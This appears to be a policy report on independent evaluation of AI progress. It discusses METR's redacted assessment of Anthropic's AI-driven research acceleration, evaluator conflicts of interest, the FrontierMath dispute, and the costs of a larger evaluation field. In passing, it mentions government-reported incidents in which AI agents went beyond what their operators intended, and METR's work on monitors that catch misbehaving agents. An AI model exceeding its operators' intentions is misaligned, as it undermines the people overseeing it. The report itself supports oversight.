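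This share matters as much as the speed-up itself to a forecaster who wants to know about AI-led research. If v is the overall speed-up and s is the share of the acceleration that AI caused, progress without AI's help would have run at 1 + (1 − s)(v − 1) times the old rate. Dividing v by that number gives the AI R&D acceleration:

AI R&D acceleration = v / (1 + (1 − s)(v − 1))

With METR's central figures, this is 2 / 1.2, or 1.67, which rounds to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. The formula assumes that the contributions are additive.

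| Overall speed-up | AI caused half of the acceleration | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3.00 |

If progress has doubled, lowering AI's share from 80% to 50% reduces the result from 1.67 to 1.33. Keeping the share at 80% and lowering the speed-up from 2 to 1.4 has about the same effect. Outsiders can compare the overall speed-up with public benchmark scores, but they have almost nothing to check AI's share against.

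### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR stated that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

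Redactions in METR's earlier work had done less damage than those in the Anthropic assessment, which hid much of the support for the conclusions from readers. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. None of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

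| METR's finding | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | How much the estimate changes with other methods | Anthropic's scores for models that outsiders can't test |
| Growth in training compute doesn't explain the rise | Very little, since Costa found no public compute estimates for closed models released in 2026 | METR's reading of Anthropic's compute figures |
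| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Some remarks from interviews and METR's general argument | The estimates of algorithmic progress and the weight METR gave them |
| No clear bottleneck prevents further acceleration | The conclusion | The details of the bottlenecks METR considered |

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it too. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's judgment in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it, whereas a single decisive measurement would only have required trust in its honesty.

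Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued against this kind of reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. Cotra accepted that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets people evaluate the evaluators, because it's hard to tell a careful investigation from a friendly one if both produce only a verdict. METR's assessment fell well short of this standard, as METR more or less acknowledged when it said readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

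### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic said the confidential details might help rival companies speed up their own work, and METR printed this explanation with the assessment. This is a serious argument. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI speed up research, describing them could help competitors do the same, which is what people who want to slow AI development fear. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much of the missing material would have been dangerous to publish and how much would only have hurt Anthropic's business.

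On November 27 Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that reasons for keeping material from the public did not justify keeping it from a committee with a duty to examine AI.

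Byrne makes a good point, because a confidential copy would inform competitors only if it leaked. But leaks are a real risk. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

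METR normally sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A committee of politicians would struggle to work that way. Anthropic could reduce the risk of a leak by letting the committee's advisers read the report on its premises without taking a copy. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would make its consent unnecessary.

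### The May review

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that this survey could not support the conclusion.

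The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 45%, which is not a very low risk, would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 1%.

Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, but did not contact those whose answers implied low risk. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response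 as a no.

Anthropic also told employees in the survey that it would use the results to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option such as "less than 1%". It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. METR had run its own tests of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research.

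METR also objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation, although AI could greatly speed up research before reaching it, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction. The November assessment supports this objection. METR found then that progress had roughly doubled in speed, even though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

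Readers could check most of the May criticism because METR described the question, the possible answers and the follow-up. In November METR had much better access, but readers could check much less. An evaluator learns more with better access, but the public learns more only as far as the company allows the evaluator to publish.

### What METR could report because of its access

Even with the redactions, METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

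The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

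These findings are fairly good evidence that METR didn't simply flatter Anthropic. The headline result is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had little reason to dislike it. Dario Amodei had called for slower development during the assessment, and a finding that progress had doubled supported his case. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors may like a company that is improving quickly.

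### Permission to publish

In May Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but a veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. If evaluators wrote ten favourable reviews and ten critical ones, and companies blocked half of the critical ones, two-thirds of the published reviews would be favourable even though every evaluator was honest. Evaluators might also soften their criticism to avoid a veto, and counting blocked reviews wouldn't reveal that.

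Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This was a useful safeguard because outsiders would have been able to see that a veto had been used. METR also said that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to a veto in October because METR had agreed to that review before the terms changed, but Anthropic again removed nothing.

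The November terms were better because METR could state where it was not allowed to show its evidence, but Anthropic still controlled the scope. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. Outsiders know about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it. An agreement that fixed the questions in advance and required the company to explain any it withdrew would protect readers more than a right to describe redactions.

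METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It needs that access for much of its work, and donors can't provide it. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, listed companies' willingness to give METR access among the factors that would decide whether it carried out audits. This dependence can matter even if a company never threatens an evaluator, because the company can invite a different one next time.

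In October 2026 Anthropic began placing evaluators inside the company for longer periods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised a METR team access like an employee's. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions.

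Embedded evaluators can notice things a company would not think to put in a file. They can also watch how staff use AI, which would be better evidence than an informal poll. But they spend their days with the people they are assessing, and may come to share their assumptions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests are a particularly good safeguard against lost independence, because a second evaluator could find out whether the first had become too sympathetic.

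### Free computing credits and job offers

METR takes no cash from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it does use the companies' free tokens, and in the Anthropic assessment it used them mostly to analyse data.

The ban on payments strongly protects against a company buying a favourable result. It protects METR less against losing free tokens, which are worth money and which a company can stop providing. Some free use is unavoidable, because outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased model. METR could reduce its dependence by paying for its ordinary use of public models. It may be able to afford at least part of this, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. It could also publish the value of each company's credits so that readers could judge the problem.

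Some evaluators disagree with refusing payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they would be in larger, established industries. An evaluator paid by many companies might depend less on each one than a nonprofit depends on the few companies that give it access. But if a company can both choose its evaluator and pay the fee, lenient evaluators have a commercial advantage. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having someone other than the company assign them would avoid this.

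Job offers can also compromise an evaluator's independence. One member of the METR team had discussed a role with Anthropic and received an offer, but declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The review could catch a biased calculation, but would be much less likely to reveal that someone had avoided a question. A rule against negotiating jobs with a company during an assessment and for some months afterwards would be a stronger safeguard, but it would make recruitment harder in a field where few people have the necessary skills and AI companies can pay them much more.

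Public bodies can also face conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs another House of Commons committee, wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research. Clifford had accepted a senior role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair. Onwurah considered this a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked whether any conflict would be too serious for the government to manage by having Clifford withdraw from particular decisions.

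### FrontierMath

A company can also influence measurement by paying for the test. In the best-known case, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of unpublished, extremely difficult mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

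In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing that role until around the time o3 was announced. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.

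None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. But outsiders could not check a verbal promise, and many of them had assumed the benchmark was independent when they read OpenAI's score. Epoch AI's apology did not fix this, but its plan for a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions, was a practical improvement.

A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal only a large distortion. Suppose a model scores 25% on 250 problems whose solutions its developer holds and 10% on the other 50. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about five percentage points, so the 15-point gap would be strong evidence that something was wrong. If the model scored 20% on the held-out set, the gap would be five points and the standard error about six, so chance could easily explain the difference.

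Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 itself in April 2025 and got about 10%. This was an imperfect check on OpenAI's December figure, because the model, its computing budget and the set of problems had all changed, but it gave outsiders a result from someone other than the developer. A company-funded benchmark needs both early disclosure and an independent retest, because disclosure alone gives readers a reason to doubt the score but no way to tell whether it is wrong. Preferably, the evaluator should also own the questions.

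### How to settle the dispute

Several evaluators could each use the same records to estimate how much Anthropic's progress has sped up and what share of the speed-up AI caused. They would agree on the questions and the definition of progress before seeing the data, work without discussing their results, and publish on the same day. Anthropic could redact its technical methods, but not the estimates or any disagreement between the evaluators.

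If three teams estimated speed-ups of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, that would be good evidence that METR's result did not depend on METR's particular judgment. If the estimates were 1.2, 2 and 3, the choice of evaluator would matter more than most of the uncertainties METR reported. The teams should come from different backgrounds, since people who have worked together may make the same assumptions. One team could be economists and another government scientists with no role in METR's work.

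Outside evaluators could start with a disagreement within METR. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated Anthropic's productivity from outside the company. He guessed that research would run twice as fast overall once individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra later calculated that the same speedup would require a tenfold gain. Company records on staffing, experiments and computing budgets could show whose assumptions were more accurate.

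Agreement between the teams would not rule out errors in the records. If Anthropic had tested its older models badly, every team would overestimate the acceleration. At least one evaluator would therefore have to run new tests on both old and unreleased models. Companies have allowed similar access before. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk study in which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Evaluators could also run the same tests at all four companies to find out whether Anthropic's acceleration is unusual.

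The redactions could also expire. Anthropic shared forecasts of a future model's performance with METR, and these will lose most of their value to competitors once the model is public. A third party could hold a sealed copy of the full report and publish each part on its agreed date. Readers could then compare the forecasts with the results and see how well METR had interpreted the evidence.

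## What a larger field would cost, who would pay and what it would need

Sending three teams of evaluators into an AI company instead of one would roughly triple the cost, and METR was already looking for money for its existing work a year ago. In its progress report for September to November 2025, METR wrote that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, which were measuring capabilities, assessing risk across the industry, and finding out how well automated monitors catch misbehaving AI agents. The total of $15 million is almost twice what METR spent in 2025, which was $8.2 million according to Impala's page of nonprofit data, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*.

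METR has since raised much more than that. Its $71 million in recent commitments would pay for a $15 million-a-year programme for almost five years, although donors may have tied some of it to other work. Its staff seems to have grown more slowly, so METR may now find it harder to hire skilled people than to raise money. It was investing heavily in hiring by February 2026, and The Star put its staff at 30 in April. In November METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

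### What the main organisations spend

Nobody can simply add up the budgets of the seven best-known organisations, because some figures are missing and the others cover different years and kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists grants, not spending. The AI Security Institute's *About* page gives an undated annual budget, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced extra money but not the number of years it covers. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* is the most detailed source for CAISI.

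| Organisation | Staff | Money | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 30 (April 2026) | Spending of $8.2 million and income of $13.6 million (listed for 2025) | The Audacious Project, other foundations and individual donors |
| Epoch AI | 13 in 2022; current number not established | $26.1 million in grants from its largest donor in 2026; spending not established | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy |
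| Forecasting Research Institute | Not established | Not established | Grants and donations |
| AI Futures Project | Not established | Not established | Grants and donations |
| Stanford's AI Index | Not established | Not established | Google, Microsoft and Toutiao were among its funders in 2017 |
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff (undated) | £66 million a year (undated), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | UK government |
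| CAISI (US) | Not itemised; NIST's whole AI programme has 93 positions (2026) | $11 million, with $27 million requested for 2027 | US Congress |

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* valued the extra £120 million at $161 million. At that rate, AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, and AISI, METR and CAISI together spend about $108 million a year. This total is a rough guide to the size of the field. AISI accounts for more than four-fifths of it, but much of AISI's work isn't about measuring progress, such as studying how to control AI systems and how they influence people, and giving grants to other researchers. But the total also leaves out four of the seven organisations and everything AI companies spend on testing their own models.

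About a third of the extra $16 million that NIST requested to expand CAISI, its AI testing organisation, would go on pay and benefits for 34 new positions. Most of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and communications. An AI evaluations scientist would earn between about $144,000 and $169,000, far less than an AI company could offer.

### Comparisons with other spending

The Star reported that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into data centres and chips for training more powerful models. Even if the total is only $200 billion, $108 million is about one dollar for every $1,850. The comparison is loose, because the larger figure accumulated over several years and many of the computers also serve customers. It also doesn't follow that measurement spending should rise in proportion. A thermometer for a large furnace costs little more than one for a small furnace, although AI tests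 need more computing power as their tasks get longer.

Statistics agencies have much larger budgets. The House bill for 2027 would give the US Census Bureau $1.5 billion, the same as in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is about 14 times the $108 million. But the Census Bureau has to survey huge numbers of households and businesses because they all differ, whereas the results of testing one AI model apply to every copy of it. A field that measures AI could therefore be important without ever needing a budget that large.

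NIST's core measurement programme is a closer match, because its staff do measurement science. In 2026 it had 1,188 positions and $332 million, about three times the combined spending of AISI, METR and CAISI. It serves many industries, so a service for a single technology wouldn't need to be as large. But AI tests don't last as long as the physical standards NIST maintains, so they would have to be replaced more often.

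NIST's core programme costs about $279,000 per position, and METR's 2025 spending divided by 30 people gives about $273,000. At $275,000 each, a field of 2,000 people would cost roughly $550 million a year. The increase requested for CAISI works out at $472,000 per position because it includes so much equipment and outside help, and at that rate 2,000 people would cost about $940 million a year. The "thousands of people" in the prediction would therefore need five to nine times what AISI, METR and CAISI together spend now.

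### Philanthropy

Many donors pay for this work because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and think early evidence would help prevent it. The Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large projects, raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR's work, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's share is roughly twice what it spent in 2025.

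Grants have grown since then. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. It also gave $2.7 million in March 2026 for a public record of data centres, and $600,000 in July for computing.

A research group that depends on one donor is at risk if that donor changes its mind. Coefficient Giving provided about 96% of the roughly $50 million in donations that Epoch AI lists with amounts since June 2022. The true share is a little lower, because the list omits donations under $70,000 and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. If Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI, Epoch AI would have to replace nearly all its donations at once. METR is less dependent on one donor, since Impala reports that no single source provides half of its revenue.

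METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which protects its independence but gives up a source of funding that could become very large if Anthropic goes public. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares so that it will have more to spend if AI advances quickly, when it thinks its work will matter most. But an AI slump would reduce the value of those shares and might also make investors less willing to pay for its research.

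METR's $71 million in commitments and Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Epoch AI total about $97 million. Donors giving that much every year could nearly double today's field. Supporting 2,000 people at the lower estimate would take almost six times as much a year. Philanthropy has been good at starting organisations, but it would need several more donors of Coefficient Giving's size to pay for a large field alone.

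### Governments

Governments pay mainly because they worry about security and want to know how their countries compare with rivals. Britain's AI minister told Parliament on September 7, 2026, that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well above that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The minister also discussed incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one at AISI.

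Less than seven weeks later, the Treasury announced the extra £120 million for AISI. The incidents may have influenced the decision more than the trend did, but ministers clearly found AISI's measurements useful for explaining why they were acting. If AISI receives the money over three years, its budget will rise by about 60%, to £106 million a year.

NIST justified CAISI's funding increase partly by the need to assess the state of AI progress in the United States and abroad. It also cited American "marketplace dominance" and the need to analyse Chinese models. These aims give CAISI more reason to test foreign models than to publish findings that might embarrass American companies.

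With the extra money, CAISI plans to publish only 12 evaluation reports on frontier models in 2030, compared with five without it. Dividing the extra $16 million by the seven additional reports gives about $2.3 million each. This overstates the cost of a report because the money would also fund research and unpublished tests, but it suggests that regular public testing of many models would be expensive.

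Government money is vulnerable to politics. For 2026, Federal Budget IQ reported that Congress had directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million to CAISI, which lets NIST spend less than that on CAISI. For 2027, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the request for CAISI at $28 million, slightly more than the figure in the budget submission. It also showed that the House planned to cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, so CAISI would be asking for more money while its parent organisation had less.

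Congress had not settled the matter by late 2026. Temporary funding was due to run out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion pledge may cover several years, but it is about 185 times the $27 million request for CAISI, which indicates that the American government is much more willing to fund the use of AI than its measurement.

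Public bodies can also expand the field by funding outside organisations. AISI helps fund METR, and both METR and Epoch AI have done paid work for the EU's AI Office. This avoids some of government's hiring problems but makes nonprofits partly dependent on the same annual budgets.

### AI companies

AI companies have the most money and several reasons to spend it on outside measurement. A credible test can reassure regulators and customers, and a company that wants its rivals to slow down needs figures it can trust. Kaplan noted that AI companies rarely share the kind of data in OpenAI's loss curve. If they agree to share it regularly, someone will have to check it.

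Some companies already pay outside evaluators. Epoch AI's clients in 2026 include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI commissioned an audit of the FrontierMath data and software to verify answers to open problems, and Google DeepMind commissioned an evaluation of its AI mathematician. Epoch AI says it requires full editorial independence over what it can publish. But it doesn't give the value of these contracts, so readers can't tell how much it would lose if a client left.

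Companies seem even more willing to give computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. In the United States, National Compute, which pools computing capacity from several providers, planned to give $100 million in credits to a government science programme, according to International Business Times' *Trump's AI Science Push Gets $100 Million Boost* (2026). Neither gift is for measuring AI progress, but the British one at face value is about 2.5 times the combined annual spending of AISI, METR and CAISI.

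Credits are worth less to an evaluator than their face value. The evaluator can't use them to pay a programmer to spend 27 hours on a task or an expert to grade the result. Credits for OpenAI's models are also useless for testing Google's, so an evaluator who relied on credits would test models more thoroughly if their developers gave more. Pooled computing capacity would help with open models, which evaluators can run on any suitable hardware.

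A common fund would put some distance between companies and the evaluators they pay. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes a partial precedent. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. Microsoft and others also pledged money, and the project had over £27 million in total. AISI or another public body could run a similar fund for tests and baselines, but companies could still stop contributing after results they disliked.

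A compulsory levy would remove that threat. If companies spent $200 billion a year on AI computing, a levy of 0.3% would raise $600 million, enough to fund 2,000 people at the lower estimate. Drug companies already pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration towards the cost of reviewing their products. An AI levy would need legislation, and companies would have good reason to lobby against it or move spending to another country. It would also raise less if AI investment collapsed, so the field would need reserves.

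### Investors and other customers

Investors have a reason to pay for forecasts of AI progress, since a better estimate of when growth will slow could be worth a lot of money. Epoch AI's clients include the AI unit of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, which commissioned research on how reinforcement learning improves with scale. Epoch AI has also worked with EPRI, an electricity research organisation, on AI's demand for power. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit to subsidise its public research.

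If we assume fifty customers each paying $200,000 a year, commercial work would bring in $10 million a year, which is more than METR spent in 2025. That could support one or two organisations of METR's size, but probably not a field of thousands.

The main difficulty is that investors gain most from information their competitors don't have, while a public record is useful because everybody has it. Epoch AI prefers projects it can publish, which limits what it can sell to investors who want an advantage. Customers also ask about their own concerns, so an investment firm might pay for a forecast of chip demand every year but never for rerunning an old benchmark.

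### Records, models and experts

Forecasts depend on comparing results over time, so old benchmarks need to be rerun. Rerunning them requires shared facilities that no single customer has much reason to buy.

The cheapest of these is a versioned archive that keeps every result linked to the exact model, test version, scaffold, computing budget and scoring method. Epoch AI and METR already publish much of their data. Costa built a small example for the 2026 audit, with 26 data tables and separate entries for corrections, contamination and changes in method. Someone would have to maintain the archive, preserve old versions and accept outside corrections. Epoch AI could run it with a few staff. NIST would be a more permanent host, but only if law or contract protected the archive from political interference.

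Evaluators also need the shared panel of models that Costa recommends. The estimate of 23 to 31 models assumes that they are as similar in ability as the ones in the audit. Evaluators could manage with fewer by choosing models further apart. In a simple straight-line comparison, the uncertainty in the slope is

standard error = σ / (s × √n)

where σ is the scatter around the line, s is the spread of the models' scores on the old test and n is the number of models. Doubling the spread gives the same precision with a quarter as many models, so eight or so well-chosen models could do the work of 31. (Very small groups need a few more, because the scatter itself becomes hard to estimate.) METR and CAISI have each put a group of models on one scale, but evaluators have no standing group in common. CAISI or AISI could maintain one, starting with open models.

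A full rerun of 31 models on 50 tasks, with six attempts by each model at each task, would take 9,300 attempts. That would cost $93,000 at an assumed $10 an attempt, or $930,000 at $100. Running only eight well-chosen models would cost about a quarter as much, so paying a statistician for a few hours to help choose them could save far more than it costs.

A shared pool of paid experts would be more expensive, since human baselines for longer tasks may soon cost millions of dollars. METR has its own contractors and has also recruited other programmers. By November 2025 about 40 developers were taking part in its second productivity experiment, up from 16 in the first, and METR had helped run a competition that drew more than 100 programmers. But other evaluators can't use the same people, and each organisation sets its own rules about experience, tools and time limits. Costa wants baselines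 to specify all three and to record who dropped out. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR helped launch, could set common rules, and a university or nonprofit could recruit and pay the experts.

### Tests, computing power and old models

Private test sets are more plentiful. METR, Epoch AI and CAISI all keep some questions secret. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there and rely on the developer not to keep them. A public body could hold the questions and test models on hardware that neither it nor the developer fully controls, with technical checks to stop either from copying the other's secrets. AISI and CAISI are plausible hosts because companies already trust them with unreleased models. They would have to let outside evaluators submit tests, which would make it harder for one government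 to decide what counts as progress.

The supply of computing power is very uneven. AISI has priority access to British public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, while Epoch AI received a separate $600,000 grant for its computing budget. Software is less of a problem, because AISI gives away Inspect, a tool for building and running evaluations, and METR has released Hawk, which runs them on a very large scale. At least one government unit uses Hawk. AISI could open part of its computing allocation to outside evaluators through a competition, as some scientific facilities do with telescope time.

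Retired models are a separate problem, because computing power doesn't help researchers test a model that its company won't run. Companies could keep each major model available to approved evaluators for five years after withdrawing it from sale. They would need to run it only a few times a year, when a test changed. They could keep the model on their own computers, while CAISI or the EU's AI Office decided who had access. A regulator could make this a condition of selling the model. Voluntary access would be cheaper to arrange, but a company might end it if an old model made its newest one look less impressive.

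### Company disclosures and forecasts

Companies have begun to publish useful figures, but each chooses which ones to publish. A standard disclosure would cover training compute, when staff first used a model, results on common tests, and how much research AI performs. It would also need to explain any change in method. Two existing standards cover part of this. STREAM sets out what companies should publish to show that their evaluations were rigorous, though so far it mainly covers chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. METR staff contributed to both.

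Neither standard would have filled the gaps left by Anthropic's redactions. The EU's AI Office is the strongest candidate to receive the confidential reports that Chan and colleagues suggest, because of its legal powers. Anthropic expects its own metrics to change if companies coordinate on pacing. It would be best to start reporting soon, because measuring the effect of an agreement requires comparable figures from before it begins.

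A public register of forecasts would be cheap by comparison. Prediction websites already record many forecasts, and groups such as the AI Futures Project publish their own, but these sources use different definitions and often revise their forecasts. The register would apply the same rules to every forecast and keep the original version after each revision.

One early proposal, *A center applying epistemic best practices to predicting & evaluating AI progress*, would go further by creating a centre to train AI groups in forecasting, publish reports on how capable particular systems are, and bring together people who disagree to design studies that both sides accept. The proposal argued that existing groups often lacked technical expertise, forecasting skill or institutional standing. The Forecasting Research Institute has the forecasting skill and could run the register, and METR or Epoch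 AI could supply technical judges for questions about other organisations' tests.

### Signs to watch before 2030

The table lists possible ways to check the four parts of the prediction. The thresholds are judgments, but setting them now makes them harder to change later.

| Part of the prediction | Recent position | Sign that it is coming true by the end of 2030 | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
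| The field will grow large | METR has about 30 staff and AISI more than 100 technical staff | At least 2,000 people work in it full time, and universities train people for it | Fewer than 500 do, and most learn the work on the job |
| It will be costly | METR spent $8.2 million in 2025 | Credible tests of one new generation of models cost several million dollars | A small team gets equally reliable results for under $100,000 by using AI |
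| Companies, nonprofits and public bodies will all take part | METR supplied 73% of the measurements in Costa's sample | No organisation supplies more than a third, and all three kinds publish regularly | One organisation still supplies more than two-thirds |
| It will need shared infrastructure | 8 of 27 closed models in Costa's sample had a public estimate of training compute | Most new closed models have one, and rivals use the same groups of models to link tests | Estimates remain rare, and every evaluator links its tests separately or not at all |

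Some outcomes would be hard to classify. AI companies might employ thousands of evaluators but never share their results outside the company, so the field would be large without being a shared science. AISI might double in size but spend nearly all the new money on defences against cyberattacks. Staff counts should therefore include only people who measure, model or forecast progress, and should record separately how many of them publish.

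If Congress pays for the expansion, CAISI's plan calls for eight reports in 2027, ten in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029. Counting the reports each year is a simple way to check on the expansion. Four or five a year would mean that the money hadn't come or hadn't helped.

Staff numbers could give an early warning too. If about 250 people work in the field now, which is a guess, it would have to grow by 68% a year to reach 2,000 by the end of 2030, with about 700 people by the end of 2028. If it had only 350 by then, it would have to grow almost sixfold in the next two years.
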